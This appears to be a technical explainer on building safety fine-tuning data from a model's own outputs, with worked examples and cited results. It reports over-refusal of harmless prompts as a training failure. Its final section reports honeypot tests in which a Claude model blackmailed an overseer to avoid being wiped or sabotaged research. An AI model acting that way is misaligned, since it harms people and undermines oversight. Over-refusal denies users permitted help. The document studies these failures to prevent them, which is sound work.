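# Using a model's existing behaviour to bootstrap training data for safety fine-tuning

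## What does it mean to build safety training data from a model's own behaviour?

Safety fine-tuning teaches a language model to decline dangerous requests, keep answering harmless ones, and handle the cases in between sensibly. The model learns this from examples of acceptable responses, which human writers or a stronger model can produce. Very often, though, developers take the examples from the same model they are about to train. They sample its responses to a set of prompts, discard the bad ones, and train it on the rest. This is usually called bootstrapping, because the model's present behaviour provides the training data for its later behaviour.

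In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) built safety training data from the responses of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers put a short instruction to refuse in front of each harmful prompt, kept the model's responses that a separate safety classifier rated safe, and fine-tuned the model on these and its ordinary answers to harmless prompts. For Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model they tried, the rate of harmful responses on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, fell from 68% to 40%. Its average on four reasoning benchmarks fell from 45.0 to 44.0.

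### Sampling, selecting, training

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, uses the example of a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which outputs 32,000 probabilities that add up to 1 at each step. Software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so the same prompt can produce different answers. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities. Any one exact wording is therefore extremely unlikely, and researchers usually look at the total probability of a kind of response, such as all refusals.

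*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a user who wants help getting into a neighbour's wifi. Suppose a developer samples four answers to this request.

| Sampled answer | Filter | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Names a password-cracking app and lists the steps | Reject | −2 |
| Warns that this is illegal, then lists the steps | Reject | −1 |
| Declines in one sentence | Accept | 1 |
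| Declines, explains why, and suggests asking the neighbour for guest access | Accept | 3 |

The filter is any classifier or rule that accepts or rejects sampled responses before training. Here it accepts two of the four answers, so the acceptance rate for this prompt is 50%. The developer keeps the best accepted answer, or both, and pairs it with the original request as a target response, which training will make more likely. In one round, the developer does this for many thousands of prompts and then trains the model on the results. The changed model can then generate candidates for another round.

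The scores in the last column can come from a judge, which is a language model asked to grade or compare responses, or from a preference model, which learns from comparisons to score each response. In the standard formula that Patel sets out, the probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores, which an S-shaped function σ converts into a probability. The scores of the explained refusal and the bare one differ by 2, so the probability that a rater prefers the higher-scoring one is 0.88. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded comparisons, which may come from people or from a judge.

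### What training does with the answers

Quite different training methods can use the same four answers. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate a fixed set of target responses. It raises the probability of each next token in the text, just as the model's original training did, but on a much smaller and better dataset. SFT on the accepted answers doesn't use the two rejected ones, so the model gets no direct signal about what was wrong with them.

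Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses them. It takes a pair, say the explained refusal as the chosen response and the cracking instructions as the rejected one, and compares the model in training with a frozen reference model. Writing π for the first and π₀ for the second, DPO minimises

−ln σ( β ln[π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)] − β ln[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)] ).

The loss falls as the probability of the chosen response, relative to the reference model, rises faster than that of the rejected response. The constant β controls how strongly the trained model is kept close to the reference model.

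In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces responses, a preference model or another scorer rates each one, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular variant, weights each response in proportion to its score minus the average for its group. The four scores above average 0.25, so the explained refusal gets a weight of +2.75 and the cracking instructions get −2.25. If all four scores had been the same, every weight would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the prompt.

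RL keeps drawing new samples from the model as it changes. "Policy" is the RL term for the model, so responses sampled from the current model are called on-policy data, while those from another model or an earlier checkpoint are off-policy. A dataset can therefore be self-generated and still off-policy. Lee and colleagues sampled all their data once, from a frozen copy of the starting model, so the data was off-policy after the first training updates.

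Developers also want to know how far training has moved a model, and for this they use the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln[P(x)/Q(x)],

which is zero when the two are equal. Sort every possible answer to the wifi request into refusing and helping, and suppose the starting model splits evenly between them. If training shifts the split to 60/40, the divergence of the new distribution from the old is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or about 0.02. A shift to 90/10 costs far more: 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, about 0.37. The order matters, because putting the old distribution first gives 0.51 for that same shift. As Patel explains, putting the new model first heavily penalises outputs that the old model would almost never have produced. RL pipelines commonly subtract a penalty of this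 form from the score, to stop the model from drifting into text that the scorer happens to overrate.

### Where existing behaviour enters

The simplest way to build this data is to have the model write it. Every candidate example is then something the model could already produce, either by default or with help. Lee and colleagues helped their model by instructing it to refuse. Bai and colleagues had theirs criticise its own draft against a written principle and then rewrite it.

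A model's behaviour can also enter the data through grading, which is easier to overlook. Bai and colleagues also asked a model which of two answers better satisfied a principle, and trained a preference model on its choices. When the grader is the model itself, an earlier version of it, or a closely related model, its preferences shape the dataset even if people wrote every candidate answer. A developer can avoid this while still using answers the model wrote, as Lee and colleagues did when they had Llama-Guard-3-8B, a safety classifier from outside the Qwen family, grade Qwen's answers.

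The model's current success rate also matters because it determines which prompts count as easy or hard. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning on arithmetic and commonsense questions, fine-tuned it on the reasoning that led to correct answers, and repeated the process. The model eventually stopped solving new problems, because the problems it always failed never produced training examples. To address this, they gave the model the right answer as a hint, had it reason backwards, and deleted the hint before training. Safety data has the same gap, because a model that complies with a harmful request on every try produces no refusals to train on for that request, which is where it needs them most.

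### Origins

Training a model on its own outputs is older than language models. In self-training, a classifier learns from a small labelled dataset, labels new examples, keeps the labels it is most confident about and retrains on the enlarged set. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes this as one of the earliest approaches to learning from partly labelled data and traces it back to work by Scudder. Language models made it possible to generate whole examples as well as labels. STaR appeared in March 2022. That December, *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) started from 175 human-written tasks, prompted GPT-3 to invent more, filtered out invalid and near-duplicate ones, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on the resulting set of roughly 52,000 instructions. Constitutional AI applied the idea to harmlessness training the same month. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment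 of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) then extended Self-Instruct to adversarial prompts, which the model generates topic by topic.

### Why developers do it

The obvious reason to build training data from a model's own behaviour is cost. Training from human feedback typically takes tens of thousands of human preference labels, according to Bai and colleagues, who replaced the labels for harmlessness with about ten written principles so that they could change the objective without collecting new human labels. Expert annotation is scarce as well as expensive, and Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, add that human feedback may become less informative once a model approaches human level in a domain. They count a process as self-improvement even if it uses outside teachers or verifiers, so long as it runs without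 continuous human labelling. Another developer's stronger model could write the examples instead, but Yan, in *How to Generate and Use Synthetic Data for Finetuning*, points out that this brings dependence on a supplier and contractual limits on what one may train. Self-generated data also costs money, since sampling ten candidates for each of 100,000 prompts means a million generations.

The other reason is that a model's own answers may disturb its other abilities less. Lee and colleagues give this a precise form. Let α be the model's acceptance rate on a prompt, p its distribution over responses, and p⁺ that same distribution with the rejected responses removed and the rest scaled up to fill the gap. Then for any distribution r made up only of accepted responses,

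KL(r‖p) = −ln α + KL(r‖p⁺).

The first term is unavoidable. It is 0.69 when the acceptance rate is one half and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. The second term is zero only if the training data has the same distribution as the model's own accepted answers, so every other acceptable dataset is further from the original model. Instructing the model to refuse changes the mix of accepted answers, which makes the second term greater than zero.

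That is a theorem about the training target. Whether the model's other abilities survive has to be tested, and most of the evidence comes from outside safety training. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) fine-tuned models on mathematics, science questions, tool use and a robotic task, and found that RL preserved earlier abilities much better than SFT at the same level of success on the new task. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted the forgetting. A simple curve relating the two accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy image-classification problem and 71% in language models.

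*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for instruction following, general knowledge and arithmetic, and its tests for forgetting included two safety benchmarks. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained to follow instructions by imitating a larger model, it gained 25 points on that task but lost an average of 28 on other tasks. With RL, it gained 18 and lost 3. The paper attributes the difference to on-policy data, although it also reports that the link between KL divergence and forgetting does not always hold.

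Chen and colleagues found that SFT on the model's own correct answers still caused severe forgetting when the answers were sampled once from the starting model. Sampling afresh at the start of each pass through the data mostly prevented it. This is a concern for safety datasets sampled only once. Training on a model's own outputs does not by itself prevent forgetting, and much of the protection seems to come from fresh samples. Lee and colleagues also sampled only once, and their models lost little reasoning ability, but they trained a small set of added weights at a low learning rate, which may explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting but also led to smaller gains on the task itself.

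### The central worry

Training a model on its own outputs may reinforce its faults. Suppose the filter passes the table's second answer because it opens with a warning. Training then makes the model more likely to write instructions that open with a warning, so the next round contains more of them, and nothing inside the loop corrects the mistake. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, described the same failure in image classifiers, which overfitted to their own wrong labels. Amini and colleagues report that others have called the accumulation of such errors a snowball effect. Bai and colleagues raised a related concern that automating the supervision of models could obscure how decisions get made.

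Flawed training data can still improve a model. When Wang and colleagues checked 200 of their generated examples, only 54% were valid in every respect, yet training on the full set raised GPT-3's score on unseen tasks by 33 points. They suggest that a faulty example often still has the right format or a partly correct answer. This is less reassuring for safety training, where a partly correct answer to the wifi request may tell the user how to break in.

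How much a developer can rely on the loop therefore depends on which responses the model's current behaviour turns into training targets and which prompts drop out. It also depends on how the developer can get better answers than the model gives by default, what happens when the judge shares the model's preferences, and when a stronger model is the better source of examples. The order of the supervised and RL stages matters too, as do whether further rounds keep making the model safer and whether weak first examples limit what later, harder training can reach. Much of the available evidence comes from mathematics, coding and search, where a program can often check the final answer. Refusals have no such answer key, so those findings may not carry over to safety training.

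## How does a model's current behaviour decide which responses become training targets?

A filter can discard some of the model's answers but can't write better ones, so the training targets are limited to answers the model has already given.

### Filtering as conditioning

With p again standing for the model's distribution over responses to a prompt and α for its acceptance rate, a developer who samples at random and keeps whatever passes is drawing from

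p⁺(y) = p(y)/α if the filter accepts y, and 0 otherwise.

Probability theory calls this conditioning. Since the same α divides every accepted response, the ratio between any two of them doesn't change.

Suppose the model answers the wifi request with cracking instructions 50% of the time, a warning followed by instructions 30% of the time, a bare refusal 18% of the time, and an explained refusal with a suggestion 2% of the time. The filter removes every harmful answer, so the acceptance rate is 0.2. But 90% of the accepted answers are bare refusals and only 10% are good, explained ones, because filtering doesn't change how often the model explains its refusals.

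The earlier formula for how far a training target r lies from the original model also comes from this. For every accepted response, p(y) equals α p⁺(y), and Lee and colleagues substitute that into the definition of KL divergence:

KL(r‖p) = Σ r(y) ln[r(y)/(α p⁺(y))] = −ln α + KL(r‖p⁺).

In the wifi example, training on the accepted answers in the proportions the model produces them requires a divergence of −ln 0.2, or 1.61, from the model's current behaviour. Training only on the model's explained refusals requires −ln 0.02, or 3.91. The extra 2.30 comes from changing the mix of refusals. So the acceptable dataset that changes the model least may not be the best one to train on.

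On harmless prompts, developers usually want the training targets to stay close to the model's existing answers. Lee and colleagues show that for any score between 0 and 1, such as whether an answer is correct, filtering can change the average by at most 1 − α, the share of answers the filter rejects. Their filter rejected about 1% of Qwen3-0.6B's answers to harmless prompts, so it could change the targets' average correctness by at most about one percentage point. It rejected 11% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which raises the limit to about 11 points. These limits apply only to the targets, and imperfect fine-tuning adds its own error.

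On harmful prompts, any habit that the filter doesn't check, such as a preachy tone, passes into the training data, and dividing by α increases its share. If 10% of the model's answers to the wifi request are preachy refusals and only 20% of its answers pass the filter (α = 0.2), half of the targets will be preachy refusals.

### Easy prompts crowd out hard ones

Acceptance rates also vary between prompts, which affects the whole dataset. For example, a developer might draw eight samples for each of 3,000 harmful prompts, divided equally into easy, middle and hard groups. Suppose the model gives an acceptable answer 90% of the time in the easy group, 20% in the middle group and 1% in the hard group.

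| Group | Acceptance rate α | Cost −ln α | Expected accepted responses | Prompts with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9 | 0.11 | 7,200 | 1,000 |
| Middle | 0.2 | 1.61 | 1,600 | 832 |
| Hard | 0.01 | 4.61 | 80 | 77 |

If the developer keeps every accepted response, the hard group supplies 0.9% of the data. The cost column shows how much the model has to change before it gives only acceptable answers, and the group that requires the most change supplies the least data.

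The last column shows the counts when the developer keeps one response per prompt, calculated as 1 − (1 − α)⁸. The hard group's share rises to 4%, but only because the developer has thrown away surplus answers to easy prompts. The other 923 hard prompts still have no target response.

A stricter rule can make the imbalance worse by selecting the prompts the model already handles well. Lee and colleagues tried a baseline that draws five samples and keeps the prompt only if all five are safe, which happens with probability α⁵. In the example, this would keep about 590 easy prompts, perhaps one middle prompt and no hard ones. The baseline did not help on Qwen3-8B, where the average of three harmful-response rates and one over-refusal rate rose from 19.6% to 21.3%.

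The same skew appears in mathematics. *DART-Math* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examined a popular dataset built by sampling equally often for every problem. The dataset had no new correct solution for 51.1% of the problems in the hardest category. That category was the largest in the original problem set, yet it supplied only 10.5% of the sampled solutions in the dataset.

### Drawing more samples

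The obvious remedy is to draw more samples for prompts with low acceptance rates. At an acceptance rate of 0.01, getting one acceptable answer takes 100 samples on average, and a 95% chance of getting at least one takes 299. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026), a paper on mathematics, gives an example schedule of 2, 10 and 100 attempts for three levels of difficulty. *DAST* (2025) also multiplies the number of samples for challenging questions. Applied to the three groups above, the 2–10–100 schedule would yield 1,800, 2,000 and 1,000 accepted responses, so the hard group would supply 21% of the data. This would require 112,000 samples instead of 24,000.

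A developer can control the result directly by setting a quota and sampling until each prompt has that many accepted responses. With a quota of four, every group ends up with 4,000 accepted responses. The easy group needs about 4,400 samples to reach that number and the hard group needs 400,000, which is 94% of all samples.

Tong and colleagues tested two quotas for correct solutions. One collected 40 for every problem. The other set the number in proportion to how often the sampling model failed, up to 192 for the hardest problems. They compared both with ordinary equal sampling, using about 590,000 examples each time. Llama3-8B averaged 35.2% across six mathematics benchmarks after equal sampling, 38.7% with the flat quota and 39.7% with the quota that favoured hard problems. Models that were already strong at mathematics gained only about one point. The sampling took roughly 150 million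 attempts and 160 days of computing on a single A100 chip.

They also tried guaranteeing just one correct solution for each hard problem, which barely helped on the harder benchmark. If safety training behaves the same way, the 77 hard prompts with a response in the table would help little, since nearly all of them have only one response.

The gains may not carry over in full. *DART-Math* used one specialised model to write all the solutions, whichever model was being trained, and that specialised model could solve over 90% of a sample of test problems within about 100 tries. A model that has never learned to refuse some type of request may not produce a good answer even after many tries. Filter mistakes also matter more when good answers are rare. If the filter wrongly passes 1% of unacceptable answers, about 0.1% of the accepted data in the easy group would be bad. In the hard group, good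 answers are as rare as filter mistakes, so about half of the accepted data would be bad, and more sampling would not improve the proportion. At very low acceptance rates, it makes more sense to steer the model or revise its failed answers than to keep sampling.

Quotas also can't help with categories of harm that have no prompts, which may happen when a language model generates the prompts too. In *DATA ADVISOR*, Wang, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024) had a model keep a running summary of the dataset, identify a gap such as cyberbullying, and write the next prompts to fill it. Averaged over three base models, the share of safe answers on CatQA, a set of harmful questions in 11 categories, rose by 51.6 points with this method and by 41.5 points with the same number of prompts generated without the guidance.

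### Taking the best of several

In best-of-n selection, a developer draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score instead of setting a pass mark. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual procedure, rejection sampling, in which a developer generates several completions for each prompt, ranks them with a reward model (another name for a preference model), and fine-tunes the starting checkpoint on the top ones. The book adds that the practical choices, including which prompts to use, are poorly documented in the literature.

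Unlike a pass mark, best-of-n distinguishes between acceptable answers. With eight sampled responses to the wifi request and the scores from the earlier table, an explained refusal wins whenever at least one appears, which happens 15% of the time. A bare refusal wins 68% of the time. Explained refusals therefore make up 18% of the acceptable winners, compared with 10% of the answers that meet the pass mark.

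The other 17% of the time, all eight answers are harmful and best-of-n returns one of them. It would produce exactly 1,000 targets for each of the three groups, so the dataset would look balanced, but about 168 of the middle group's targets and 923 of the hard group's would be unacceptable, together 36% of the dataset. Adding a pass mark removes these targets but leaves the groups with unequal numbers again.

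Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that best-of-n moves the output distribution away from the original model by a KL divergence of at most

ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 1.20 for eight samples. Earlier papers had treated this as the exact value. The proof comes with a simple counterexample, a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. As n grows, the formula increases without limit, but the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69. That ceiling is −ln α for an acceptance rate of one half. With a score that only records pass or fail, best-of-n turns into ordinary filtering as the number of samples grows.

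The bound also shows why a small divergence is not good in itself. In the hard group, any target distribution containing only acceptable answers has a divergence of at least 4.61 from the original model. Best-of-eight stays within 1.20 because most of the responses it selects are still harmful.

### The better of two bad answers

DPO needs pairs of responses, and the simplest way to get a pair is to sample two responses and label the better one "chosen". The three groups would produce the following pairs.

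| Group | Both acceptable | One of each | Both unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 810 | 180 | 10 |
| Middle | 40 | 320 | 640 |
| Hard | 0 | 20 | 980 |

Only 520 of the 3,000 pairs contain one acceptable and one unacceptable answer. Most of these come from the middle group, because the chance of a mixed pair, 2α(1 − α), is highest when α, the model's chance of giving an acceptable answer, is one half. In more than half of all pairs (1,630), even the chosen response is unacceptable.

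A preference model trained on such comparisons can't easily fix this, because it learns only from differences between scores. Adding ten points to every score would leave its predictions unchanged, so no particular score means "safe enough". RL with group-relative weights has a related weakness. If four answers score −2, −2, −2 and −1, their average is −1.75, and the last one gets a positive weight even though it still explains how to break in. RL draws fresh samples after each update, so this could be a step towards refusing, but in a fixed dataset the least bad answer remains the target.

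Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, found that the problem is widespread in two public datasets that developers often use for safety training. They had GPT-4o-mini label the safety of each response in 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and 49,388 single-turn pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF. It labelled 82.2% of the chosen responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe and 87.2% of the rejected responses in HH-RLHF as safe.

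| Pair | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

Judging by Kumar and colleagues' own counts, very few pairs are the wrong way round, although they describe the PKU-SafeRLHF labels as effectively inverted. The "chosen" response in PKU-SafeRLHF is the safer of two that are usually both harmful, while the "rejected" response in HH-RLHF is the less helpful of two that are usually both harmless. Some pairs are backwards, though. In one HH-RLHF example, a user asks for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address, and the rejected response declines to give it.

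Kumar and colleagues kept only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs (11.8%). On 200 other responses, the judge's labels matched human labels 93% of the time. Of its 14 errors, 13 were harmful responses labelled safe, so the reported share of unsafe chosen responses is probably slightly too low. The main experiments all use the filtered pairs, so they don't measure how much the filtering helped.

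Training on pairs with two acceptable answers can make a model less safe. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) sampled two responses to each unsafe prompt from the model about to be trained, labelled refusals as better, and used a reward model to break ties. The models already refused most of the time, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

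The DPO loss depends only on the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses, so it can fall while both become less likely, provided the rejected one drops faster. Two refusals have similar internal representations, so lowering the probability of one tends to lower the other's too. In a one-word version of the experiment, with "No" as the chosen answer and "Never" as the rejected one, much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

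The paper's remedy scores each pair by how similar the model's internal representations of the two responses are, then discards the most similar pairs. Training on the 5% with the lowest similarity raised refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more pairs were kept. Pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tended to have low similarity, so the method largely agrees with the simpler rule that Kumar and colleagues used. With either method, a developer will probably discard most pairs.

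### When every refusal passes

A filter that checks only for harm scores a thoughtful refusal no higher than a one-line one. It may even pass the short one more often, because an answer that explains the danger and offers an alternative has more room for content the filter rejects. If the model writes both kinds equally often, and the filter passes 99% of the short refusals but only 80% of the long ones, short refusals will make up about 55% of the targets.

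Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, tested how the form of a refusal affects the trained model. They split the responses in 256 safety examples into a stock refusal sentence and the reasons for refusing, then fine-tuned base models on different combinations of these parts, along with 1,024 ordinary instructions. On XSTest, a benchmark of harmless but alarming-sounding questions such as how to blow up a balloon, Llama-3.1-8B answered 48% after training on the stock sentence alone, 39% after training on the sentence followed by reasons, and 71% after training on reasons alone. It complied with 2% to 6% of plainly harmful requests in all three cases, though the reasons-only version was at the upper end of that range on one of the two test sets.

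How a refusal opens matters more than its length. Adding an explanation after "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" in the training responses did not reduce false refusals, but moving that sentence to the end raised the share of harmless questions the model answered from 39% to 60%. Kim and Kim argue that the stock opening teaches the model to react to surface features of the prompt. A larger model edited their training responses, so the result is evidence about the form of the targets, not about self-generation. But a model that habitually opens with an apology will repeat that opening throughout the training data it generates, even after filtering.

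*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers a compatible explanation for over-refusal, which is that the model learns to associate refusing with harmless wording in the harmful training prompts. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B's probability of refusing a normal prompt rose to about 10% in the early and middle phases of safety fine-tuning.

Developers counter this by adding harmless prompts with helpful answers to the training data. *DATA ADVISOR* (Wang et al.) found that a Mistral model trained only on safety data gave safe answers more than 99% of the time, but its score on a general knowledge test fell by 16.9%, to below the base model's score. Adding about 9,000 ordinary instructions restored the balance between safety and general performance.

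Harmless prompts need a different filter from harmful ones. A refusal to explain how to blow up a balloon is safe, so a harm filter accepts it. If a model wrongly refuses 20% of harmless questions and the filter passes everything it writes, 20% of the examples meant to correct the model will teach it to refuse. The developer has to reject refusals on these prompts and include enough questions that sound dangerous but aren't, because the model is most likely to get those wrong.

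## How can a model be led to write better examples than it gives by default?

To get better training targets than filtering allows, a developer has to change how the model writes its answers. One way is to add an instruction to the prompt when the model answers, then delete that instruction before training. Another is to have the model rewrite its answer using a written principle as a guide.

### Context distillation

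Context distillation means sampling responses with a helpful instruction in the prompt, then training on them with the instruction removed. The developer puts an instruction c, such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant", before a harmful request x and samples responses y from p(y|c,x), the model's distribution given both. A filter discards the failures. The developer then pairs each remaining response with x alone and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. Lee and colleagues did this with their instruction to refuse.

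Leaving the filter aside, the average SFT loss on these pairs is

E[−ln π(y|x)] = constant + KL(p(·|c,x) ‖ π(·|x)),

where π is the model in training. The loss is lowest when the model answers without the instruction just as the original answered with it. An instruction that doesn't change the model's answers therefore teaches it nothing.

Suppose an instruction changes the answers to the wifi request like this.

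| Answer | Default | With instruction | After filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracking instructions | 50% | 5% | 0% |
| Warning, then instructions | 30% | 5% | 0% |
| Bare refusal | 18% | 45% | 50% |
| Explained refusal | 2% | 45% | 50% |

The instruction reduces the average number of samples needed to get an explained refusal from 50 to about two. It also raises the share of accepted answers that include an explanation from one in ten to half, which a pass mark can't do. However, the resulting targets are further from the model's default behaviour, with a KL divergence of 2.12 instead of 1.61.

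On hard prompts, an instruction reduces the number of samples needed but not how much the model has to learn. If the model gives an acceptable answer 1% of the time by default and 50% of the time when instructed, the developer needs an average of two samples to get an acceptable answer instead of 100. But the trained model won't be given the instruction, so training has to raise its rate from 1% to nearly 100% either way, and the minimum divergence is still 4.61.

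*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open chat models, describes an early use of the technique for safety and credits the idea to earlier work by Askell and colleagues. Meta's team wrote the instructions by filling in templates with adjectives such as "responsible", "respectful" and "wise". Annotators had also labelled each prompt by type of risk, so the team could add an outline of a good answer for that type. For misinformation, the outline was to refute the false claim, give evidence, and point to further reading. Both kinds of instruction raised the answers' scores from a safety preference model, and the outlines raised them more.

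The published example reflects less well on the outline. The prompt asked for a silly guide to convince someone that the moon landing was faked, and the model declined in both cases. It also stated that the landing was not faked when given the general instruction, but with the outline it talked about fact-checking in general and never refuted the claim.

Vague answers like this were a known side effect. The instruction helped most when the original answer had scored badly. When the original was already good, the model tended to overemphasise the instruction and raise generic concerns. The team therefore kept the new answer only if the preference model scored it higher than the original. They also used the method only on adversarial prompts, because it led to more false refusals on ordinary ones.

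Most of the evidence that this worked is scores from the same preference model that chose which answers to keep. Meta also didn't rely on distillation alone. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) points out that the safety evaluations still put a safety prompt in front of the finished model to improve its results.

### When the model writes the instruction

A model can write the instruction that leads it to produce better examples. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment*, gave Qwen3 models a small set of harmful and harmless prompts and asked for a guideline for telling them apart. Each model tested its guideline on further prompts, looked at up to eight harmful requests it had missed and eight harmless ones it had refused, and rewrote the guideline. After four revisions, it chose the version that scored best on its own tests. The researchers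 then sampled answers with the guideline in the prompt and kept those that refused harmful requests or answered harmless ones. They fine-tuned the model on 200 of each kind, with the guideline removed from the prompt.

The test prompts came from WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that resemble them. These are the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Condition | Safe on harmful prompts | Answers harmless prompts |
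|---|---|---|
| No guideline | 48.6% | 96.7% |
| Guideline in the prompt | 95.7% | 96.2% |
| Fine-tuned, guideline removed | 90.0% | 83.3% |

Fine-tuning preserved most of the safety gain, but the model lost some of its ability to recognise harmless requests. With the guideline in its context, the model could check each request against a written rule, whereas the training examples showed only the results of applying that rule. The model seems to have learned the refusals more readily than how to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding more data of the same kind raised safety to 98.1% with the largest training set, but the model refused many more harmless requests once the set went beyond 150 to 200 examples of each kind. Attackers who adapted their prompts to the fine-tuned 8B model still succeeded about half the time.

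The performance of the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, depended heavily on the instruction, and it could follow a better guideline than the one it wrote. Its average score on the two measures was 77.6% with its own guideline and 92.8% with the one written by the 8B model. Under the 4B guideline, a fictional setting was a reason to answer, while the 8B guideline required the model to refuse certain requests even in fiction.

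### Rewriting a draft

Asking a model to rewrite a flawed draft lets it correct mistakes that an instruction given in advance would have to anticipate. Suppose the model answers the wifi request with a warning followed by the cracking steps. The developer shows it the request, this draft and a principle, such as that answers should not assist with illegal acts and should offer a lawful alternative where one exists. The model deletes the steps, keeps the warning and suggests asking the neighbour for guest access. The developer then trains on the original request and the final answer, leaving out the draft and the principle.

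Bai and colleagues built their first supervised training set by having a model rewrite its own faulty drafts. Rewriting is still context distillation in a broad sense, with the faulty draft as part of the temporary context. Its practical advantage over filtering is that every prompt gets a candidate answer, including prompts where the model's default answers are almost never acceptable. It works only if the model can recognise faults that it didn't avoid while writing. For example, a model that treats a warning as sufficient when giving harmful instructions will improve the warning and keep the instructions.

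Safety training can also replace failed answers without editing them. Fine-tuning a safety-trained model on ordinary tasks, such as mathematics or medical questions, can weaken its refusals. Mixing in the original safety data would help, but companies rarely publish it. In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) had each model recreate some of this data. They told the model that it had refused a request in one of 38 areas of harm, asked it to repeat the request, and started its reply for it. The model then answered the requests it had produced, and the researchers removed near-duplicates and irrelevant or odd-looking requests along with their answers.

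WildGuard, a safety classifier, usually flagged fewer than 10% of the answers as unsafe. Fang and colleagues tried discarding the flagged examples and, separately, a method they call revision. For revision, they showed the model the request again, followed by a statement that the request was harmful and an instruction to refuse. The model never saw its failed answer, so this was context distillation applied only to failures. Safety examples made up 10% of the fine-tuning data. The table gives the share of unsafe responses after fine-tuning, averaged over five ordinary tasks and four sets of safety prompts.

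| Safety data added | Llama 3 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.28% | 0.95% |
| All answers to the remaining requests | 5.99% | 0.57% |
| Unsafe answers discarded | 4.99% | 0.55% |
| Unsafe answers replaced | 0.58% | 0.50% |

Replacing the unsafe answers helped Llama 3 much more than discarding them, which helped only a little. Replacement made the model safer than it was before the ordinary fine-tuning, when its rate was 3.73%. OLMo 2 had few failures to replace, and its differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. With replacement, Qwen2.5's rate fell from 16.4% to 10.7% and Mistral's from 45.5% to 13.7%, so both remained far less safe than Llama 3. Public data was sometimes a poor substitute. BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, raised Llama 3's rate to 31.6% even after the researchers removed the answers labelled unsafe.

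The large gain for Llama 3 fits the earlier arithmetic on hard prompts, but Fang and colleagues changed two things. They replaced answers with corrected ones, and they sampled these and ordinary safe answers in equal numbers where they had enough. The equal sampling raised hard prompts from less than a tenth of the safety data to about half, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the corrected answers from the effect of their extra weight.

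Raising the share of safety data in the training mix from 10% to 30% made Llama 3 less safe again. When the model was trained on grade-school mathematics, its unsafe rate on WildJailbreak was 0.86% with the 10% share and 8.07% with the 30% share. Fang and colleagues blame noise in the larger volume of added data. The supply of hard cases may also have run short, leaving more easy ones in the mix.

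WildGuard both selected the answers to replace and scored the final models, so some of the improvement may reflect its particular criteria for safety. The experiments also did not measure over-refusal. One failure the paper describes is Llama 3 agreeing to write a murder scene for a crime novel. An instruction to refuse turns that answer into a refusal, which a novelist could reasonably consider a mistake.

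### Training on honeypots

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from acting unethically on their own initiative, which is a harder target than refusing a request. They used honeypot evaluations, test scenarios that offer the model a tempting but unethical way to reach its goal. In one, the model learns from a company's emails that it will soon be wiped and that the employee overseeing this is having an affair, which it can threaten to expose. Other scenarios offer a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time, averaged over the three kinds of scenario.

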